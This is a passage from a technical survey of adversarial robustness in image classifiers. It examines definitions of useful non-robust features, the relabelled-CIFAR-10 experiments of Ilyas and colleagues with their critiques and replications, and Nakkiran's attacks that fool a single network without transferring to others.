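| 1 | 0.636 | 0.018 | −17.0 |

A weight of 0.036 is enough to make the mixture non-robust at radius 0.5, and it lowers usefulness by less than 0.001.

With a weight of 0.1, the mixture has a correlation of 0.995 with r, and all its information about the label comes from r. It still meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature. Goh calls this a flaw because such features arise from contamination "rather than something more fundamental".

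In Goh's sum of weak directions, unlike in the mixture, the fragile parts carry the signal, but the definition does not distinguish the two cases. Suppose 320 perpendicular, uncorrelated directions each have a usefulness of 0.05, and the data have a standard deviation of 0.2 along each. Their sum has a usefulness of 0.894, which falls by 5 per unit of radius. The mixture's usefulness follows almost exactly the same line. An attack on the sum reverses the signal itself, whereas an attack on the mixture leaves the signal in place and outweighs it with n.

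### Changing a feature where no data fall

The mixture loses less usefulness for a given drop in robustness when the data vary less along n, and it loses none when they do not vary along n at all. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every image of a dataset with classes of equal size. Adding 1,000 times that pixel's value to a feature does not change the feature's value on any image in the dataset. But an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.01 can brighten the pixel on every image labelled −1. This raises the feature by 10 on those images and lowers its robust usefulness by at least 5.

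Nakkiran claims that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on the data distribution. Nakkiran does not give a construction, but a simple one shows the idea. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely inputs, 1 with label +1 and −1 with label −1. The feature sign(x) equals the label on both, and no perturbation smaller than 1 changes its value on either. Define a copy that equals sign(x) at 1 and −1 but has the opposite sign everywhere else. The copy also has a usefulness of 1, but the slightest perturbation reverses its value, so its robust usefulness is −1 at every radius above zero.

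This works because robust usefulness depends on a feature's values at perturbed inputs, some of which lie where no data fall. The feature can take any values there without affecting its usefulness.

Image datasets leave plenty of room for such copies. In the datasets that Risse and colleagues measured, images of different classes are at least about three attack radii apart. Even images of the same class cannot fill the space between them, because an ordinary image file stores each number as one of only 256 values. A perturbation that is not a whole number of steps between these values always leads to a point where no stored image can lie.

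The same freedom can make a fragile feature robust. If all the inputs in a dataset are more than 2ε apart, we can give every other point the value that the feature has at the nearest input. A perturbation of size ε then changes nothing, and robust usefulness equals usefulness. For classes at least 2r apart, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, give an explicit formula for a robust feature:

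f(x) = ( dist(x, X₋) − dist(x, X₊) ) / 2r

Here X₊ and X₋ are the sets of inputs with positive and negative labels, and dist is the distance to the nearest member of the set. The sign of f matches each input's label at that input and at every point less than r from it. So when the data are sparse, a feature's values on the data do not determine whether it is robust.

Altered copies exist even when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, which gives positive probability to every region of the space. Take any useful feature and change its value to −2 wherever the first input number has a finite decimal expansion, such as 0.25, and to +2 wherever that number is any other fraction, such as 1/3. The first number of a randomly drawn input is a fraction with probability zero, so the feature's mean, variance and usefulness stay the same. But every ball contains points of both kinds, so the adversary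 can always lower the product of label and feature to −2. The robust usefulness of the altered feature is therefore at most −2 at every radius above zero.

The infimum makes this possible because changing a function at a single point can change its infimum, whereas changing it on a set of probability zero does not change its average. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, describe the same difficulty for classifiers. Two classifiers that differ only on a set of probability zero have the same standard error but can have different robust error.

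### What the objection defeats

Nakkiran wanted an "intrinsic" definition, one that depends only on the geometry of the data distribution and not on the family of classifiers or the training sample, but knew of no satisfactory one. The altered copies show that the 2019 definition is not intrinsic. Any dataset with a useful feature also has a useful non-robust one, so the mere presence of useful non-robust features reveals nothing about a dataset's structure.

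That undermines one argument of Ilyas and colleagues. They write in a footnote that the "mere existence" of useful non-robust features is enough to show that models will stay vulnerable unless training discourages their use. In the dataset with inputs 1 and −1, a non-robust copy exists, but this gives no reason to expect a trained classifier to resemble it. Engstrom and colleagues concede in their reply to critics that the existence of non-robust functions that generalise well does not mean that any model will learn them, and that perhaps only certain architectures can.

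The objection does not affect the highest robust usefulness that a dataset allows, as calculated with optimal transport. That value is a maximum over all features, and adding fragile copies to the candidates cannot change it.

The objection also does not affect claims about what a particular training method learns. A trained network has a definite value at every point, including points where there are no data, so its robust usefulness is a definite number whether or not some other function agrees with it on the data.

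Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove a claim of this kind in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They consider m training inputs in d dimensions, each of length √d and nearly perpendicular to the others, and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a ReLU unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise). One such network classifies every training input correctly, and changing any of these classifications takes a perturbation of size proportional to √d. The network has a separate hidden unit for each training input, active on that training input and no other.

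Training can lead to a less robust network. Vardi and colleagues study gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If gradient flow drives the training loss to zero and neither class is rare, a perturbation of size about √(d/m) changes the resulting network's answer on every training input. If m is proportional to d and the inputs are close enough to perpendicular, this size stays constant as d grows, while √d increases. The theorem covers only datasets with fewer inputs than dimensions, but in their experiments the same perturbation also changed the answers on almost all inputs of much larger datasets.

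These two networks are a natural example of the pairs that Nakkiran describes. They give the same answer on every training input, but at radii between the two sizes, one has robust usefulness 1 and the other has −1. The theorem is informative because it establishes which of the two networks results from training.

The harmful perturbation is also the same for every training input, apart from its sign. It points along the sum of all inputs, each multiplied by its label. This is the direction of E[yx], the average that limits the break-even radius of linear features. The length of E[yx] is about √(d/m) when the inputs are nearly perpendicular. So the trained network is no more robust than a linear feature could be, up to a constant factor.

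Li and colleagues make a similar point about networks trained with more detailed labels. In their theoretical model, gradient descent on such labels finds a network that keeps the predictive features separate and is more robust. But they also construct a less robust network that fits the detailed labels perfectly, so robustness depends both on the labels and on which fitting network gradient descent finds.

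### The replies and the fixed-target test

Ilyas and colleagues accept Goh's point in a remark at the end of their presentation of the definitions. But they argue that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation of their results, and that their findings are therefore stronger than what can be stated using the definitions.

The argument relies on the fixed-target dataset, the version of the relabelled images in which the true class determines the new label. Engstrom and colleagues say that an attack on a mixture would reverse only its useless part, and the numbers for f support this. With two classes, an attack of radius 0.5 towards the opposite class shifts n by about 25 in the direction of the new label but shifts r by only 0.004. Since r still follows the true class, its correlation with the new label is about −0.90.

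A classifier trained on this set would learn to rely on n. If it used r at all, it would learn to treat r as evidence for the opposite label. On unaltered test inputs, n gives no information about the label and using r this way gives mostly wrong answers, so the classifier would do no better than guessing, and probably worse. But networks trained on the fixed-target version of CIFAR-10 did better than guessing.

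The copy of sign(x) would fail this test too. The attack on the copy might move the input at −1 to −0.99 and label it +1, then move the input at 1 to 0.99 and label it −1. A new classifier with a single boundary between these points would learn that negative numbers have label +1, and would be wrong on both original inputs. The authors don't address the charge of vacuity in their reply to Nakkiran, but their experiment partly answers it.

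The answer is partial because the test applies to all the features a trained network uses together, not to each one separately. If the test succeeds, at least some of the fragile parts carry a signal that generalises, but many of the network's other features could still be contaminated. The result also depends on how the new network learns, so the test is not the intrinsic definition that Nakkiran asked for. Goh was surprised that the experiment separates mixtures from sums of weak signals, and described finding a succinct definition that does the same as an open problem.

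### Possible repairs

Two ways to repair the definition are to limit which functions count as features and to change the infimum. The table shows how four such changes affect each construction.

| Change to the definition | Goh's mixture | Copy altered in gaps | Copy altered on a set of probability zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only continuous features | Still non-robust | Still non-robust | Excluded if the data fill the space |
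| Only features that a network has learned | Still non-robust if learned | Excluded unless learned | Excluded unless learned |
| Essential infimum, data distribution | Still non-robust if the data fill the space | No longer non-robust | No longer non-robust |
| Essential infimum, data plus a Gaussian | Still non-robust | Still non-robust | No longer non-robust |

**Continuous features.** A continuous feature cannot jump at isolated points, but it can still change quickly in the gap between inputs. In the dataset with inputs 1 and −1, a continuous copy can equal the label at both inputs and change to the opposite value within a distance of 0.01, with a slope of 200.

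Limiting a feature's Lipschitz constant L does little to separate artificial copies from real patterns. Because γ(ε) ≥ ρ − Lε, every useful non-robust feature of either kind must have L above ρ/ε. In the dataset with inputs 1 and −1, all perfectly useful features have the same values on the data. At any radius ε below 1, a limit of 1/ε or less on L excludes all the non-robust features among them, and any higher limit admits copies.

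Another option is to count only individual input coordinates as features, which leaves nothing to alter off the data. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) mainly defines a coordinate's robustness by the distance between its class means, but an appendix instead calls a coordinate non-robust if perturbations can make its distributions in the two classes nearly the same. These definitions can disagree. If the class means are 2.1ε apart, an adversary cannot bring them together, yet the perturbed distributions may almost coincide. Two classes may also have equal means but distributions of such different shapes that no allowed perturbation aligns them. Both definitions leave out the nonlinear functions that networks compute, which the 2019 paper set out to explain.

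Several later papers count only what a network has learned as features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* and *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) treat the outputs of units just before a network's final layer as features, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* also speaks of features learned by a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues also used these units when they built their robustified dataset.

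This restriction makes the existence of useful non-robust features an empirical question. The claim in the title of the one-class paper, which concerns networks trained on examples of a single class, would make little sense if every function counted as a feature. The restriction does not remove Goh's problem, because a unit can still mix a useful signal with a useless, sensitive one. It also defines features relative to a network, so a dataset no longer has non-robust features by itself.

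Counting every feature that some algorithm could learn would be less tied to a single network, but the answer would depend on the sample size. Prach and Lampert prove that for any sample size there is a family of classification problems that each have a classifier with perfect robust accuracy. On these problems, a suitable algorithm always finds a linear classifier with perfect standard accuracy, but the robust accuracy of any learning algorithm, averaged over the family and the samples, is below 51%. Robust features exist in these problems, but no algorithm can reliably learn them from that many examples.

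**An essential infimum.** The essential infimum is the lowest value left after ignoring sets that have probability zero under some reference distribution. If the reference is the data distribution, it removes both kinds of copy, because the adversary can reach only regions where data occur. Bungert and colleagues show a drawback with the same two inputs, 1 and −1. Every classifier has a robust error of at least one half at radii between 1 and 2 under the ordinary definition. With the essential infimum, a classifier whose boundary lies anywhere between the inputs has no robust error at any radius below 2, since the adversary cannot leave the data points.

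On a sample of images more than ε apart, every feature, including the patterns that real attacks exploit, would then be exactly as robust as it is useful, so no feature would be non-robust. The adversary can move everywhere again if the reference is the data distribution plus a Gaussian, which Bungert and colleagues suggest for another purpose. The essential infimum then still ignores the altered fractions, but copies altered in gaps are non-robust again.

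Bungert and colleagues set out to prove that an optimal robust classifier exists. They show that, with a suitable reference distribution of this kind, one can change any classifier on a set of probability zero so that the ordinary and essential versions of its robust error agree. The lowest possible robust error is therefore the same in both versions.

### Stability without labels

Other definitions leave out the label and depend only on how much a feature's value can change. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) call a feature robust if, for all but a small share of inputs, no perturbation of size ε can change its value by δ or more. A constant function would meet this condition, so they also require the feature to vary over the data.

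Garg and colleagues' definition is stricter in one respect than that of Ilyas and colleagues, which lets a robust feature lose most of its correlation with the label. But it is much weaker in another, because it doesn't guarantee that a stable feature carries any information about the class, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge.

The altered copies would count as unstable under this definition too, since it considers every point in the ball. But Garg and colleagues look for the most stable feature that a dataset allows, and unstable copies don't affect which feature that is. They let a feature assign values to a whole dataset at once and require those values to change little when every input moves by up to ε. To find such a feature, they join every pair of inputs closer than some threshold and choose values, with a fixed variance, that differ as little as possible between joined inputs. If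 the data form two clusters, with distances of at most 4ε within a cluster and at least 10ε between them, a threshold of 6ε joins all inputs within each cluster and none across clusters. The feature then takes one value on the first cluster and a different value on the second. Moving every input by up to ε changes a distance by at most 2ε, so the feature still separates the clusters.

In practice this requires the distance between every pair of inputs, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets. Garg and colleagues tested a linear classifier using 20 such features on MNIST. For large enough perturbations, one version was more accurate than an adversarially trained network. But they had computed the perturbations to fool that network, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower their classifier's accuracy.

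Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, define stability for image corruptions such as fog and noise. For each unit in a network, they divide the change in its output by the change in the image and average this ratio over the data. A unit is robust to a given corruption if the average is below a threshold. The definition uses no infimum, so altering a feature at points that the corruption never produces does not affect the average. But the average is little guide to how a unit responds when an adversary chooses the worst change. A unit that always returns the same value would also count as robust, because the definition does not require the output to vary.

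Whether stable units help with classification is then a separate question, which *Suppress and Diversify* tests experimentally. Yang, Shi and colleagues ranked the units in the first stage of a ResNet-18, a common image network, by stability. They set either the more stable or the less stable half to zero and retrained a final linear layer on clean images. Across 15 types of corruption, networks that kept the more stable half lost less accuracy than those that kept the less stable half.

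## CIFAR-10 images relabelled after an attack

Only experiments can show whether trained networks rely on useful non-robust features. Nobody can list the features a network uses or measure ρ and γ(ε) for each, so Ilyas and colleagues built new versions of the CIFAR-10 training set in which, as far as possible, only certain kinds of feature predicted the labels. They then trained new networks on these versions.

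### The correlations each dataset should have

For two of the datasets, Ilyas and colleagues changed each image x slightly, to x′, and replaced its label y with a target class t. In the random-target dataset they drew t at random, and in the fixed-target dataset a rule determined t from y. They stated their aim in terms of E[t·f(x′)], the correlation between a feature and the new label:

| Feature on the original data | Random-target dataset | Fixed-target dataset |
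|---|---|---|
| Useful and non-robust | above 0 | above 0 |
| Robust | about 0 | below 0 |
| Not useful | about 0 | any value |

Features that are not useful on the original data may take any value in the fixed-target dataset, because relying on them cannot improve accuracy on unaltered test images.

The third dataset, the robustified one, has correct labels but rebuilt images. Let F_C be the set of features that an adversarially trained network C uses. The aim is

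E_R[ y·f(x) ] = E_D[ y·f(x) ] if f is in F_C, and 0 otherwise

where E_R is the average over the robustified dataset and E_D the average over the original data. Every feature that C uses should stay as useful as it was, and every other feature should become useless. This condition does not mention γ(ε). It selects robust features only to the extent that adversarial training has made C rely on them.

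### Building the relabelled datasets

Ilyas and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, trained in the ordinary way. They gave each training image a target class, either chosen at random from the ten classes or the next class in the dataset's numbering, so that cats became "deer". They then ran 100 steps of PGD towards the target within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and stored the perturbed image with the target as its label.

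The random draw includes the true class, so about a tenth of the images keep their label. Excluding the true class would have made the new label slightly informative about it, since no picture of a frog would be labelled "frog".

Nobody can list the non-robust features, so Ilyas and colleagues use the ordinary network instead of a list. They reason that if such a small perturbation makes the network confident that the image shows class t, some non-robust features must now indicate t. The robust features should still indicate the original class, y, since people still recognise it.

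With two classes, the claim about robust features follows from the definition. The fixed rule then swaps the labels, so t = −y, and for any perturbation δ that the attack finds within the ball,

E[ t·f(x+δ) ] = −E[ y·f(x+δ) ] ≤ −γ(ε)

Every feature that is robust at the attack radius is therefore negatively correlated with the new labels. No such inequality applies to the non-robust features. The attack targets the network's output and may leave any particular non-robust feature unchanged.

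With ten classes, the guarantee for robust features is weaker because neighbouring classes share some of them. Cats and deer both have four legs, for example. A network that learned only to tell animals from vehicles, and gave one answer for each group, could classify 20% of the test images correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing. An accuracy slightly above 10% on the fixed-target dataset would therefore prove little.

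The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong input and 1,000 weak ones, suggests what to expect from a successful construction. Suppose an attack leaves the strong input alone and, wherever the new label differs from the true one, shifts every weak input by 2η towards the new label. The weak inputs then have the same relation to the new label as they had to the true one.

| | Original data | Random-target | Fixed-target |
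|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the strong input with the label | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Correlation of the weak inputs' average with the label | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Accuracy on original data of the best classifier for each dataset | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The best classifier for the fixed-target dataset counts the strong input as evidence for the wrong class. This lowers its accuracy on the original data by only about half a percentage point, because the weak inputs usually outweigh the strong one.

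### What networks learned from the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. They used an ℓ2 radius of 3 for restricted ImageNet, whose images are larger. The table gives the 2019 results on unaltered test images.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
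|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks learned a lot about the true classes from both relabelled datasets. The baseline for restricted ImageNet is less obvious, but learning only the most common label can hardly explain the 64.4%. Always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test images follow the same proportions as the classes, since dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the nine groups. But if the rule relabels dogs as cats, as the order of the groups suggests, a network that had learned only the most common training label would answer "cat" and nearly always be wrong.

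Ilyas and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of similar photographs, in case years of research on the standard test images had inflated the results. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%.

Others have reproduced the result, though the exact figures vary. Engstrom and colleagues record replications from 2019 in which Goh reproduced both experiments with ℓ2 attacks, and Nakkiran reproduced the fixed-target experiment with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and found that it worked under many variations. Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in 2026 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets. The fixed-target figure is ten points lower than in 2019 but still far above what guessing or shared robust features would give.

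### Why fixed targets are the stronger test

With random targets, robust features start out uncorrelated with the new labels, but the attack can give them a small positive correlation. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, PGD at radius 0.19 could also move the strong input by 0.19 towards the target on every data point, which would raise that input's correlation with the new label from 0 to 0.19.

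Such a small correlation can have a large effect at test time. A classifier that used only the strong input, with a positive weight, would be right on only half of the relabelled examples. Its training loss would still fall slightly, and it would be right on 95% of unaltered examples. The new network's accuracy could therefore come from a robust feature that the attack had barely changed. With fixed targets, the same attack changes the strong input's correlation from −0.9 to −0.71, and a classifier that relied on that input would learn the wrong class.

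Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this effect could contribute on CIFAR-10. The 2019 definition of a robust feature covers only two classes, so Goh proposed two versions for more classes, both with an ℓ2 radius of 0.25:

- For at least one class, the feature's robust usefulness is zero or more.
- The feature comes from a robust model whose prediction stays the same throughout the ball around at least 80% of the test images.

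Each version alone is somewhat lax. The first admits features with a robust usefulness of exactly zero, and the second would admit a model that always gives the same answer. Goh used ten linear features from a robust linear model, one for each class, and these features satisfy both versions. Because they are linear, Goh could verify this by calculation, without searching for attacks.

Goh then trained linear classifiers on the relabelled datasets using only these ten robust features. On ordinary test images, the random-target classifier scored 23.5% and the fixed-target classifier 6.81%. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that is the restricted ImageNet result, and the corresponding CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. The random-target classifier therefore beat guessing by 13.5 percentage points, about a quarter of the new network's 53.3. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, since nonlinear robust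 features might contribute more.

The attack's radius of 0.5 is a weakness of the check. A feature that is robust at 0.25 may be non-robust at 0.5, so some of the 23.5% may come from features that count as non-robust in the original experiment. The fixed-target result makes this less likely, because a classifier trained on the ten features should have scored well above 10% there too if the attack had reversed them.

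Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on fixed-target data, and that the random-target result should be interpreted more cautiously. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the concern is valid and say it was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target dataset.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) also scored the fixed-target network against the shifted labels, which are the answers it would give if it had learned to link robust features with the next class. It gave the true class for 43.7% of the test images and the next class for 16.2%. If its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the next class would have received about 6%. The misleading robust features therefore did influence the network, but less than the non-robust ones.

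They then repeated the construction with an adversarially trained network. An attack of this size seldom changes such a network's answer, so the perturbations should add few non-robust features that predict the target. A network trained on the resulting fixed-target data gave the true class for 5.8% of the test images and the next class for 65.5%. A network trained on the random-target data had an accuracy of 25.2%. This is well above the 10% expected by chance and close to Goh's 23.5%, as one would expect if robust features had leaked into the labels, although Ilyas and colleagues treat it as a poor score.

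### Rebuilding images from a robust network's features

The robustified dataset tests the opposite prediction. If ordinary training produces fragile networks because non-robust features predict the label, ordinary training on data without those features should produce a more robust network.

The features that C uses are the activations in its second-to-last layer. Call the function that computes them g. For each training image x, Ilyas and colleagues searched for a new image x_r that minimises

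‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

and gave it the label of x. The search starts from another training image, chosen without regard to the label of x, and takes 1,000 steps of gradient descent, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1.

The random starting image is meant to make features outside F_C useless, because any feature the search leaves unchanged comes from an image whose class is unrelated to the new label. This works only if the search does not alter those features, and Ilyas and colleagues say they have no way to enforce that.

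They trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way and attacked it with ℓ2 perturbations of ordinary test images. They also used the same procedure to build a control dataset from a standard network's activations.

| Training method and data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
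| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robustified images started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control shows that the robustness gained from rebuilding images depends on which features the rebuilt images preserve. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps, lowered the robustified network's accuracy at radius 0.25 by at most two percentage points, so a weak attack does not explain its robustness.

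Still, the robustified network is much less robust than the network whose features it was meant to learn. Some of the gap comes from the images it was trained on. At radius 0.25, a robustified network had 77.33% robust accuracy on its own training images, 62.49% on new images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. About half of the drop is the usual difference between training and new data, and the other half is the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. The gap between the two networks is wider under other attacks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% for a robustified network and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one.

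Changing only the training images can make ordinary training produce a partly robust network, so the training method cannot be the sole cause of fragility. The experiment is weaker evidence that the rebuilt images contain only robust features.

### Learning from another network's mistakes

The results from the relabelled datasets have another possible explanation. A trained network was used to produce the images in both, so the new network might only be recovering what the first one had learned. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that this is a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another.

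Wallace showed that the effect does not require adversarial perturbations. After two passes over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a ResNet-18 classified 62.5% of them correctly. Wallace discarded the correctly classified images and relabelled the other 18,768 with the network's wrong predictions, leaving the images themselves unaltered. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set, higher than the fixed-target network of Ilyas and colleagues.

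The training images can even come from a different task. Wallace took a network trained to 99.1% accuracy on handwritten digits and used it to label the Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these mislabelled pictures then classified 91.04% of handwritten digits correctly.

Wallace's third example is the most awkward for the theory, because its labels follow no pattern. Wallace placed 32 points at random in a square, gave them random labels and trained a small network to fit them all. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, where guessing would get about 16. No feature of a random point predicts a random label on new data, so the second network must have learned the first network's fit to those particular points.

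Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying the first network's weights cannot explain their results, since the experiments also work when the two networks have different architectures. They conclude that the new network must be learning the same features, as they had claimed. They think Wallace's mislabelled photographs work in the same way. A half-trained network may link green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network can learn that link from the mislabelled horse and will then often label real frogs correctly.

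This answer seems right for CIFAR-10, where the test images are new, so copying chance patterns from the first network's training set would not have helped. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that matching a model's predictions is not always enough to recover the model. Nakkiran built attacks that produce images whose labels match the first network's predictions, but a new network trained on these images learns nothing useful.

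Wallace's experiments show that success on mislabelled data is not by itself evidence of *non-robust* features. A green background is a robust feature, and in Wallace's dataset the information about the classes lies in which images the first network got wrong. The labels on Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images do not depend on such mistakes. With random targets, the choice of image is unrelated to the label, so only the small perturbation can connect the image to its label. With fixed targets, the original image indicates the wrong class.

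### Medical images

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet consist of everyday photographs, and their useful non-robust features might be specific to such images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeats the random-target experiment on five medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection. The datasets range from tissue samples to ultrasound, with every image reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

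For each dataset, the researchers trained a convolutional network on the original images, without pretraining, since other data might have supplied extra features. They kept the training images that the network classified correctly, attacked each one towards a random class within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, and trained a new network on the attacked images. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, so that favouring a common class does not raise a network's score.

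On all five datasets, the networks trained on relabelled images scored well above chance on unaltered test images. Their accuracy was 59.24% on the tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

The researchers also trained networks to resist attack by penalising any difference between a network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed version. The table gives these networks' balanced accuracy with no attack and under AutoAttack at 4/255.

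| Dataset | Images | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Tissue samples | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| OctMNIST | Retinal scans | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slices | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| BreastMNIST | Ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

Ordinary networks and networks trained on relabelled images had almost zero accuracy under the same attack. Without an attack, ordinary networks were 2 to 12 points more accurate than the robust ones, and an ordinary network had 88.55% accuracy on the tissue samples.

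The order reversed when the researchers corrupted the test images with noise, blur, changes of contrast and similar defects. Ordinary networks fell to 24.89% on the tissue samples and 27.72% on the retinal scans, whereas the robust ones scored 45.78% and 60.90%. The robust network failed to do better only on the chest X-rays. None of these defects is an adversarial attack, so the definition of a non-robust feature does not by itself predict the drop. The researchers attribute the drop to the ordinary networks' reliance on non-robust features, and this explanation fits the similar drop in the networks trained on relabelled images. They did not test whether training on corrupted images would narrow the gap.

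The researchers also repeated the experiments at a larger radius, 8/255. Robust networks became slightly less accurate on every dataset, as expected if fewer features stay robust at that radius. The networks trained on relabelled images gained a little accuracy on some datasets and lost more on others, but all stayed well above chance.

The study used only random targets, so Goh's objection applies to it. Some of the 59.24% on tissue samples could come from robust features that correlate slightly with the new labels, and finding out how much would require a fixed-target version.

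### From test accuracy back to the definition

Training on the relabelled images shows that networks can learn useful features from small perturbations even when more robust features point to the wrong class. Different architectures seem to learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on the ordinary test set after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks of that architecture. This is expected if adversarial examples transfer because networks share non-robust features, although five architectures is a small sample.

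The step from networks to individual features is approximate. The conditions on E[t·f(x′)] apply to every function of the input, but the experiments measure only the accuracy of a new network on ten or fewer classes. Nobody measured ρ or γ(ε) for the features that this network learned. Their properties are instead inferred from its accuracy. Only the small perturbation linked images to the correct use of their labels, so whatever the network learned must have been useful and easy to reverse. That inference is fairly safe for the fixed-target dataset and less so for the random-target one. For both datasets, it does not identify a particular feature or show how much of the first network's accuracy depended on features of this kind.

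## Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

New networks learned about the true classes of CIFAR-10 from perturbations made with ordinary PGD. A different attack might succeed by exploiting a pattern peculiar to one trained network and useless for predicting the labels of new images. The definitions do not distinguish these cases. A two-class network with 95% standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy, treated as a single feature, has a usefulness of 0.9 and a robust usefulness of −1, so it counts as a useful non-robust feature regardless of why the attacks succeed.

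### Fooling one network and no other

Nakkiran built an attack that looks for such quirks. Ordinary PGD towards a target class t changes the image x′ so as to lower the loss L(f, x′, t) of the attacked network f. Nakkiran's attack instead lowers

L(f, x′, t) + E_i[ L(f_i, x′, y) ]

where y is the true class and the f_i are other networks trained for the same task. The added term is small when those networks are confident of the true class. Suppose the attack is turning a dog into a plane. Planes usually appear against the sky, so PGD may make the picture slightly bluer. If the other networks also associate blue with planes, this raises the added term, and the attack has to look for a change that affects f alone.

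Goh's mixtures of a robust feature and a useless one show how such changes can exist. Suppose two networks compute r + 0.1n₁ and r + 0.1n₂, where r is the robust feature from the earlier example and n₁ and n₂ are useless features as sensitive as n. If all three directions are perpendicular, an attack of radius 0.5 on the first network shifts the first network's total by 2.5 and the second's by only 0.004. Even ordinary PGD attacks would hardly transfer between these two networks. Such attacks often do transfer between real networks, so real networks must also share fragile features.

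Nakkiran attacked a ResNet-18, using ten other ResNet-18s with different random starting weights as the ensemble, and then tested the attacked images on a new network outside the ensemble. The radius was 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2, the latter five times the ℓ2 radius that Ilyas and colleagues used. Nakkiran also repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which each attacked image is labeled as the next class. The last two columns show how often a network trained on these images classified unaltered test images as their true class and how often as the next class.

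| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | True class after relabelling | Next class after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fools the network it targets almost as often as PGD does, but it almost never makes another network give the same wrong answer. A network trained on its images learns to link the visible contents of a picture with the wrong label, so its accuracy on the true classes falls far below the 10% expected from guessing.

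The fixed-target figures may understate how much useful information the perturbations contain. The added term rewards any change that makes the ensemble more confident of the true class, so the attack may add patterns of the true class to an image that is then labelled as the next class. Random targets avoid this problem because the true class then does not predict the new label. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, the non-transferring images gave 11.3% accuracy with random targets, against 62.0% for ordinary attacks, and 7.8% against 33.4% with fixed targets. The 11.3% is close to guessing, so these perturbations contain hardly anything a new network can use to recognise the target class.

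Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, which is enough to show that fixing defects in models will not eliminate all adversarial examples. They also saw Nakkiran's images as support for their account. The images do not transfer, and a new network learns little from them, which fits the 2019 finding that transfer and learning from relabelled images tend to increase together.

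The reply is sound, but Nakkiran's attack shows that a network might still be vulnerable to adversarial examples even if training could remove every useful non-robust feature from it.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's attack shows that networks trained on CIFAR-10 have weaknesses of their own, but CIFAR-10 also contains useful non-robust features. To separate the two, Nakkiran built a dataset with no such features. Each image has the same dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 numbers) and is either white (all numbers near +1) or black (all near −1). Random noise shifts each number by up to 0.1. White images are labeled +1 and black images −1, except that 10% of the labels are flipped.

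The average of all the pixel values is a linear feature with a variance of almost exactly 1. It agrees with the label nine times in ten, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An ℓ∞ adversary can move every number by ε, which gives

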